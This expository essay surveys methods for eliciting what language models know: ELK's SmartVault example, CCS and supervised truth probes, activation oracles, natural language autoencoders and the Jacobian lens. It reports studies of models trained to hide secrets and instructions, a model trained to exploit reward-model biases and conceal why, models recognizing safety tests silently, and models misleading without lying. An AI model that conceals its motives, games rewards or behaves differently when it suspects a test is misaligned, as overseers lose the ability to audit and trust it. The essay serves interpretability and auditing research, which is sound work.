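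A 2026 case comes closer to producing new knowledge. The interpretability company Goodfire and the biology company Prima Mente examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and reported that it relied heavily on the length of the fragments. This signal is easy to check in other patients and might lead to a much simpler test. But it is a statistical association that doesn't explain the disease and may reflect how a laboratory handled the samples.

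The strongest laboratory confirmation came from a model's ordinary output. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used versions of Evo, a DNA model, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made roughly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. This shows that the model had learned a great deal about which genomes work, but the researchers could generate and test its sequences without understanding what it had learned.

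### A network as a microscope

Chris Olah, who has led much of the research on the insides of neural networks, came up with microscope AI, an idea Byrnes came to doubt. Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post on Olah's views. Developers would train a network to predict some part of the world, and people would use what they found inside it to make their own decisions. The network would only help them see something in the data that they couldn't see unaided.

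Reading concepts and relations directly from a network is attractive for safety because nobody has to trust the network's answers or goals. If a network has learned that a certain protein drives a disease, biologists can test that claim without relying on anything the network writes. Because the network isn't continuing a document, this method also avoids the problem of getting only what the document's likely author would write.

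The main objection is that people have to understand what they find. Today's tools recover simple facts reasonably well but miss much of the rest, and a network that surpasses people may use concepts with no human equivalent. Even if the tools improve enough to recover this knowledge, people will need time to understand it, while an agent can use it immediately. Developers who wait for people to learn from a network may therefore fall behind those who let it act.

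The chess study gives a sense of how much effort it takes people to learn a network's concepts. Some of the best players in the world each worked through dozens of difficult puzzles covering three or four concepts, and afterwards they still matched AlphaZero's move less than half the time. Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. For choosing moves under time pressure, learning the network's concepts is a poor substitute for running the network. The approach suits science better, because a finding about a disease needs to be understood only once before other people can use it.

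## Probes that look for what the model treats as true

The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts one at a time. Someone who just wants an answer only needs a way to tell whether any given statement is true according to the model's own representation of the world. A probe for truth would provide this, and it would be more general than the relation maps.

The difficulty is making sure the probe detects truth and not something that usually accompanies it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

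### A diamond and a camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. It contains a network that predicts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions. A search program tries many sequences and chooses the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the predicted video would still look perfect. But the network must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards.

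Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train it on videos that people can judge with confidence, hoping to get a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has worked out. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and puts it into words. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

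On the training videos, a person would correctly judge what happened. Both reporters therefore give the same answers and have the same loss, so gradient descent doesn't favor either. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people misjudge one video in 100, it can match every label by copying their mistakes, while the direct translator matches only 99%.

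A text predictor may be even more likely to end up with a human simulator, because it already computes what people would write about a topic, and a reporter could reuse that computation. The query interface would then give the likely author's answer instead of the true one, which is the problem it is supposed to avoid.

### Why harder examples don't settle it

An obvious remedy is to train on videos that fool the person watching, with labels from someone who knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the vault and try to trick another. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the video wrong.

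But a reporter that imitates a person careful enough to check all 100 weaknesses still answers correctly. It would fail only if the SmartVault used something no human knows about, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

AI assistants could help people discover such effects, and the operator could then use them in training. Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent may find some knowledge with much less computation than science needs, so people might never catch up with the predictor with reasonable resources. They also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But that model may have no concept of a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to say whether the diamond is there.

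Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. They show that none of these training sets rules out a human simulator, though not that a human simulator is the likelier outcome. They conclude that training must also favour the direct translator for some reason other than its fit to the data. In his Scientist AI proposal, Yoshua Bengio tries to avoid the problem by designing a predictor from the start to be queried about truth.

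### Contrast-consistent search

A statement and its negation can't both be true. A method that relies only on this fact uses no human labels, so it can't copy mistakes from them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

They take a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The model processes both texts, and they record its activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. The probe then turns each set of activations, φ(x), into a number between 0 and 1:

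p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a direction in activation space, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the θ and b that minimize the average of this loss over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0. Both terms are necessary, as some example values show:

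| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The top row is a good result. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy the first term perfectly, but the second term penalizes it. The bottom row gives the opposite answer to the top row and has the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50%. They also describe a way to choose the end without labels.

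CCS got 71.2% of the answers right, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own outputs got 67.2%, after an adjustment so that each answer came up half the time. A similar probe trained on the correct answers got 83.7%. T5 alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the four-point gain over the models' outputs, with its accuracy rising from 58.8% to 71.5%. On GPT-J, the only one of the five models with the same general design as GPT-3, CCS got 61.7%.

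Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like a probe finding the truth behind a false output, but the added text may have disrupted the outputs because it was unfamiliar rather than because it was false. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a series of *correctly* answered questions had a similar effect on the model.

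### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without detecting truth. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, such as whether the question mentions a banana, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of 0. The first term of the loss is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0.

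The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They gave the probe film reviews to sort into positive and negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Whether a probe did this depended only on its random starting values.

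They then replaced the random words in each prompt with a statement of whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic and got every topic right except companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly gave the right answer.

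Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes in the first Alice experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after her name matched the one at the end, rather than representing her opinion.

Still, the general worry that CCS could find some group's or person's beliefs instead of the truth is convincing. A network that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs is fairly consistent, so adding more rules of logic wouldn't do much to separate them from the truth.

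Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make the same point with probabilities. For any statement x,

Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore pass the negation test as well as a probe for "true". When they tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with simple facts and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Most of the probes had a low loss because they had learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one.

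*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix CCS with a different normalization. It notes that even after normalization removes the most prominent feature, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

The consistency term may not contribute much. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% by finding the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, a method that ignores consistency between the two answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method and CCS gave similar answers.

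Farquhar and colleagues also tested the methods on TruthfulQA with and without the Professor Smith prompt, a context marker that asks for literal answers that avoid common myths. Accuracy on Chinchilla was higher with the prompt. They argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. But the prompt may also affect whether the network computes a statement's truth at all. Burns and colleagues list this computation as a requirement for CCS, since a probe can't read a result that the network hasn't computed. If the prompt does affect this, a query interface may need a good context marker too.

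### Labelled statements and the word "not"

The alternative is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann did this with short statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, then tested the probe on a subject it hadn't seen. A probe on LLaMA 30b's last layer was right about scientific facts 82.6% of the time. It did worse than guessing on negated versions of these facts, such as a denial that the earth orbits the sun, getting only 40.8% right. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 52.6%.

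The probe had apparently learned something that accompanies truth in ordinary sentences but not in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that this may be close association between words. "Beijing" and "China" are as closely associated in a true sentence that places Beijing in China as in a false one that denies it. If the training data include both ordinary and negated sentences, association no longer predicts the label.

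Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of LLaMA-2 models on simple, unambiguous statements. True and false statements formed separate groups, but the direction from false to true sometimes differed between kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements that one number is larger than another was opposite to the direction for statements that one number is smaller, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were the same. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

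They also checked that the direction they had found didn't just track how likely the text was. For negated statements about what Spanish words mean, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was −0.89, so a probe for likely text would get most of these statements wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann raise the conceptual objection that a probe could get true answers from activations that the network doesn't use as a judgment of truth. Similarly, a man could get good forecasts of share prices by reversing everything his uncle predicts. The forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle, but he wouldn't believe them or act on them. Marks and Tegmark's experiments also help with this objection. They report that they could make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its activations. This is evidence that the model uses the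 direction they found, at least when it judges simple statements.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that sees only the wording of each statement. Both were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations. The wording classifier judged about 49% of the translations correctly, while the probes judged about 97% correctly on both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model. The wording of a number comparison doesn't help in judging a Spanish translation, so the probes must have found something more general than wording.

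But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right 7% of the time on the smaller model and 55% on the larger, 70-billion-parameter one, which is hardly better than guessing.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the problem with negation depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. They handled both kinds well only in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann used three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, which may partly explain why their probes failed. Testing only on statements like those in training wouldn't have revealed the problem with negation, so truth probes also need to be tested on statements of a different form.

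### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In most of these tests, the model has no reason to output anything false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a reason by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of error when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, the answer counted as correct for Bob was the true sum with its first digit increased by one. They made 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

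The probes were trained only on Alice's questions, for which the right answer and the model's output were the same. A probe could therefore fit the training data by detecting either one. Testing it on Bob's questions showed which one it had detected.

Mallen and colleagues measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's errors and Alice's knowledge the probe recovered:

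share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on Alice's. The best method, a supervised probe on pairs of opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the two. When it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. Supervised probes on the middle layers usually predicted the true answer, while those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output.

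This is a good reply to the claim that probes only find whatever correlates with truth in their training data, but it is a weaker defense of CCS. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Because it needs no labels, it can also train on all the questions, including Bob's, as its inventors intended. Trained that way, it recovered only 15%.

The experiment has two limits as a test of the original problem. First, the competing explanation was what the model would output, not what a person would believe, so the experiment did not test whether a probe was a direct translator or a human simulator. Second, Mallen and colleagues added Bob's errors through small changes to a model that already represented the right answers. A text predictor learns popular misconceptions together with the facts, so it might separate the two less cleanly. The results also depended on question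 format. For one model, Mistral 7B, the average share recovered fell from 63% to 41% when the prompts used a variety of formats.

### Facts a model ranks correctly but never states

Whereas Mallen and colleagues had to create a gap between what a model knows and what it outputs, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for an existing one. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. If there is one right answer and three wrong ones, and the right one ranks second, the share is 2/3. A model has hidden knowledge if a scoring method that uses its activations does better than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

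They tested three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They scored each answer from the model's output in three ways, using the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. They used a linear probe for the internal score.

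The probe found more knowledge in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would turn up at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95% of the time, so most of these answers were probably rarer than that. A context marker that made such an answer ten times as likely might raise its probability from 0.1% to 1%, and the model would still almost never give it. A probe may therefore reach some knowledge that a marker can't.

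But the probe can only recognize a right answer that has already been suggested. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to pick from the model's own samples, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the model's usual answer. They estimate that a further 40% gain was out of reach because the right answer never appeared in the samples.

Part of the gap may also come from an unequal comparison, because the probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions on the same four relations, while the output scores used no training. A better prompt or some fine-tuning might get the model to express some of the knowledge that looks hidden. The facts are obscure rather than controversial, so they don't show whether a model represents the truth behind a popular misconception.

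### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) also uses consistency, but without a probe. Its method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that support one another. In the version for large datasets, a base model first labels every example. A program then removes contradictions and divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the *other* groups, then relabels the group with that copy. It repeats this for several rounds, so a label tends to remain only if the model can predict it from the rest.

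According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method has matched the results of fine-tuning on correct labels, although nobody gives it any. The paper treats coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to all the labels together:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the label of example i. If the model assigns each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, their joint probability is about 0.00003. Random labels, at 0.5 each, would have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so labels that follow a single clear pattern are far more probable.

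Two clear patterns are harder to separate. Suppose the model gives each label for "what most people believe" a probability of 0.92, and each label for "what is true" a probability of 0.90. Over 100 examples, the first set of labels is about nine times as probable as the second, so the search will prefer it.

According to the theory, the method works when the pretrained model's expectations are close to the process that generated the data. This is plausible for questions that people usually answer correctly, but a model trained on human writing may expect the wrong labels for questions that most people get wrong. The method could then return a coherent set of misconceptions, as a human simulator would.

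### Using truth probes in 2026

Most of these experiments used older models. Du's finding that a base model's truthfulness direction still works after post-training suggests that the basic results may carry over to newer models, but those could be harder to read if training has taught them to conceal something. Lie detectors have tended to do much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which develops a way to read knowledge that a model won't reveal, includes a model trained to evade the readout. It recommends using the readout alongside other checks in an audit.

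A truth probe whose errors are partly independent of the model's is useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's own answer, because a disagreement between them shows people which answers to check. But the probe shouldn't be the only evidence for a claim that nobody can check.

A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. Berger (2026) points out in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that lie detectors assume a model deceives by making false statements. He tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. The SmartVault could mislead its owner this way by reporting that the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal, which would be true even after a robbery. To catch this, the owner would have to apply the probe to a statement about the diamond itself.

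## Decoders that answer questions about a model's internal state

A truth probe scores one statement at a time, and someone has to write each statement first. A decoder that answers questions about a model's activations in plain language would be much closer to the interface Byrnes imagined. Researchers have built several such decoders since 2024. These decoders feed activations from one model, the target, into a second model, usually a modified copy of the target, which writes the answer.

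The first decoders needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, put activations into a prompt in place of ordinary words and let the model continue from there. But a model has not been trained to read its own middle-layer activations as input. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced later that year, trains a decoder to do this. Each training conversation begins with an instruction to the target model, such as to act like a pirate. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions about things like the assistant's tone. The researchers use the instruction to determine the right answers.

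### Training and testing an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LatentQA decoders on a much broader mix of tasks, hoping to get one that could answer any question. They used about a million examples:

- 64,000 were LatentQA questions about the target's instructions.
- 336,000 were yes-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive, what tense it was in, or whether a statement was true.
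- 600,000 asked the oracle to predict the words just before or just after the place the activations came from.

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each question mark:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

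Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so activations from different layers have a similar influence. The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one, each of 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. A user demanded the word, and the model didn't reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the activations from this exchange and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction in its prompt and concealed it from the user. The oracle recovered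 the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

These are good results for a tool that was never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but the oracle didn't always beat ordinary prompting. The best method that used only the model's output was to have the model continue a message beginning with words like "The secret is". This worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, so a well-chosen prompt could extract at least some of the secrets.

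An oracle can also read the difference between two models' activations on the same text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful advice about a single subject, such as finance, and asked them for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An auditing agent given the oracle's description of the difference scored 2 out of 5 on average, which means it usually identified the subject. An existing method got the same score but needed tuning for each task.

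### Descriptions that have to reconstruct the activation

Training on questions requires examples in which people already know what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid most of this requirement by training two models together. The verbalizer reads an activation h and writes a description z of a few hundred words at most. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to output the original activation. Training minimizes the average squared error:

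L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always outputting the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score went up. The researchers therefore start by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they train both models on the resulting summaries. This stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that reconstruct well. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only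 slightly, which suggests the two models were not relying on a hidden code. But the readable style comes from Claude's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge these guesses introduce unknown biases.

The user of a natural language autoencoder can't choose the question, so it is not strictly a query interface, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned some verbalizers to answer questions. These verbalizers did better than a decoder without such preparation, though a simpler preparation, predicting the preceding words, was often about as good. Small changes in a question's wording changed the scores by as much as 10%.

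The autoencoders' main test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during post-training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI auditor succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

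The autoencoder helped auditors connect a behaviour they had already seen to the idea of reward-model bias, but it didn't help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they usually found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help further.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used autoencoders to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized safety tests without saying so. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the autoencoders' descriptions indicated this awareness in 16% of transcripts, although the model never expressed it. The figure was 26% on a coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe the true rate, so the researchers checked the measurement by changing things that should affect it. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured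 rate, and adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised it.

### The Jacobian lens and what a model can put into words

Both kinds of decoder are large networks that could add something of their own. A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, produces only a ranked list of words, but it comes directly from the target's own computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026. It extends the method that Hernandez and colleagues used for single relations. Instead of averaging Jacobians over a few examples of one relation, it averages them over a thousand varied texts and over all later positions in each text:

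J = E [∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is an activation in a middle layer, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position. J therefore describes how a small change in h affects, on average, what the model is about to write or might write later. To read an activation, a program multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last step, which gives every token a score. Sutradhar and Roger used this lens to look for signs that a model internally represented a tagged statement as false.

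Each token has its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can produce. They compare it to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a shared store that many processes in the brain can read from and write to.

Their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that this small part of the activations has a large effect. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its representation of that item for that of another. When they swapped only the part inside the J-space, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the part outside, even though the outside part made up about 93% of the representation's variance.

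The J-space also contains intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

But models also use a great deal of information without it passing through the J-space. In two experiments, the researchers replaced information in the J-space and gave the model different tasks that depended on that information:

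| Information replaced | Task | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language of a passage, from Spanish to French | Name the language | Spanish | French |
| | Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| | Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Length of a line, from the 40s to the 60s | State the number of characters | 46 | 65 |
| | Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
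| | Continue the text with lines of similar length | Correct line breaks | Same line breaks |

No numbers appeared in the lens when the model only had to continue the text, although it must have tracked the line length to break the lines correctly. The number appeared once somebody asked for the length. Knowledge that nobody has thought to ask about might work the same way. A regularity in biology might help a text predictor predict the next word of a paper without ever entering the J-space. A well-chosen question might bring it in, but the experiments don't show that this would work for a regularity with no name.

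The lens can only show concepts that have a single token. For example, "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words that a reader has to put together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, and it finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers. An idea no human has had is unlikely to have a token of its own, so the lens would at best show a loose group of related words.

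According to Anthropic, a model can recall simple facts without the J-space, but the evidence is mixed. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, but scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, fell well below those of a smaller Claude model. Recognizing a fact and producing it may depend on different parts of the activations. That would fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that probes can detect answers a model never gives.

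The J-space accounts for no more than about 10% of the variance in the activations, while a natural language autoencoder with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% unexplained. Its descriptions could therefore score well while omitting most of what the model can report. The two figures come from different models and measures, so this is only a possibility. The same reward also favors descriptions that include information outside the J-space, which the lens would not detect.

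### Where a decoder's answer comes from

Suppose a model reads a report on a drug trial, and a decoder outputs that the drug damages the liver. The model may have represented the damage, or the decoder may have recovered roughly what the report said and inferred the damage from that, as it would if the report were in its own prompt. The second process is called text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a decoder using it can perform as well as a true oracle.

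Text inversion would make a decoder useless for elicitation, because its answer would be no better than the one it would give after reading the same text. The oracles' training encourages inversion, since about 300,000 of the million examples reward an oracle for reconstructing the words that came before the activations. Some of the decoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained heavily on this task tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question. Natural language autoencoders sometimes quote their input too, but they can't copy all of it, because their descriptions are shorter than the texts used in training.

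One control is to ask about facts that aren't in the prompt. In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues designed a test called PersonaQA to do this. They fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people, then gave it a prompt containing only a person's name. LatentQA decoders did not do significantly better than chance at reporting the facts.

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people. From activations on a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva", their oracle had to state the person's favourite food or country of origin. On open models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference there. The facts were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights, so the oracles must have got some of them from the activations. Asking the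 fine-tuned target models directly worked far better than reading their activations, with over 80% of open-ended questions about these people answered correctly.

The secret-word test has the same advantage, because the word was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights. The encoded instruction is a weaker test because it was in the target's prompt, so an oracle that reconstructed the code could in principle have decoded it on its own.

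The information in a decoder's answer may also come from the decoder's own weights. In the audit, the autoencoder began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. Its descriptions sometimes named the study, but the verbalizer might have been recalling it rather than finding it in the activations. Some evidence against this is that autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward-model bias, and earlier work hadn't found the relevant features at that layer either. If the verbalizer were only recalling its training, the layer should have mattered less.

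Somebody who only wants the information might not care which explanation is right. A copy of the target contains what the target learned, so a fact from the copy's weights is still hidden knowledge. But if the fact came from those weights, the decoder's training elicited it, and further training of the target might have done the same without reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves describe the audit result as autoencoder training eliciting the model's latent knowledge.

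A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the target model thought its user was Russian, the oracle could plausibly guess "yes". An autoencoder gets no question, so its output is stronger evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and in one case the autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the model replied in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. These examples support the descriptions much more strongly than their plausibility does.

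Researchers can also check a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, a description suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. In another case, a prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed something the model was using to decide. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the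 researchers could not easily reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Invented answers

Activation oracles are often wrong. They missed the secret word 79% of the time and the encoded instruction 41% of the time, and on open models they got about 86% of the facts about invented people wrong. Karvonen and colleagues never trained them to express uncertainty, so the oracles frequently answer even when they have little information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, the oracle made up a story about a memorable brand name.

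Descriptions from natural language autoencoders also include details that aren't in the text, such as made-up quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the rate of false claims as substantial and found that it stayed about the same throughout training. The false claims usually fit the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a real Korean chronicle that the text doesn't mention. General claims about a text's theme are more reliable than specific ones.

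Claims that recur at several nearby positions in the text are also more likely to be true. This is a useful rule for an auditor, but a decoder with a consistent bias would repeat its mistakes too. The researchers deleted individual claims and ran the rest of the description through the reconstructor. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

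All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can read. The rate of false claims is unknown for claims about the model's own reasoning and for claims about the outside world that don't appear in the text.

Decoders can also miss things. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the decoder's descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than the model's own output did. The researchers sampled only 50 positions in each long transcript, but even the descriptions from positions right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

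### Whether a decoder has found a new fact about the world

None of these studies reports a decoder revealing a fact about the outside world that couldn't be elicited from the target model itself. Researchers had trained the secrets into the models, and the other successes concern what a model was planning or how it interpreted its situation. In the closest case, a Jacobian lens readout showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had inferred a protein's function from its sequence. The prompt didn't state the function, but Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model was unable to state it when asked.

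A decoder may not be worth the effort for ordinary factual questions. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could detect when a model was making something up, but simple prompts also did this well. Training a decoder on questions with known answers also leaves uncertain whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator.

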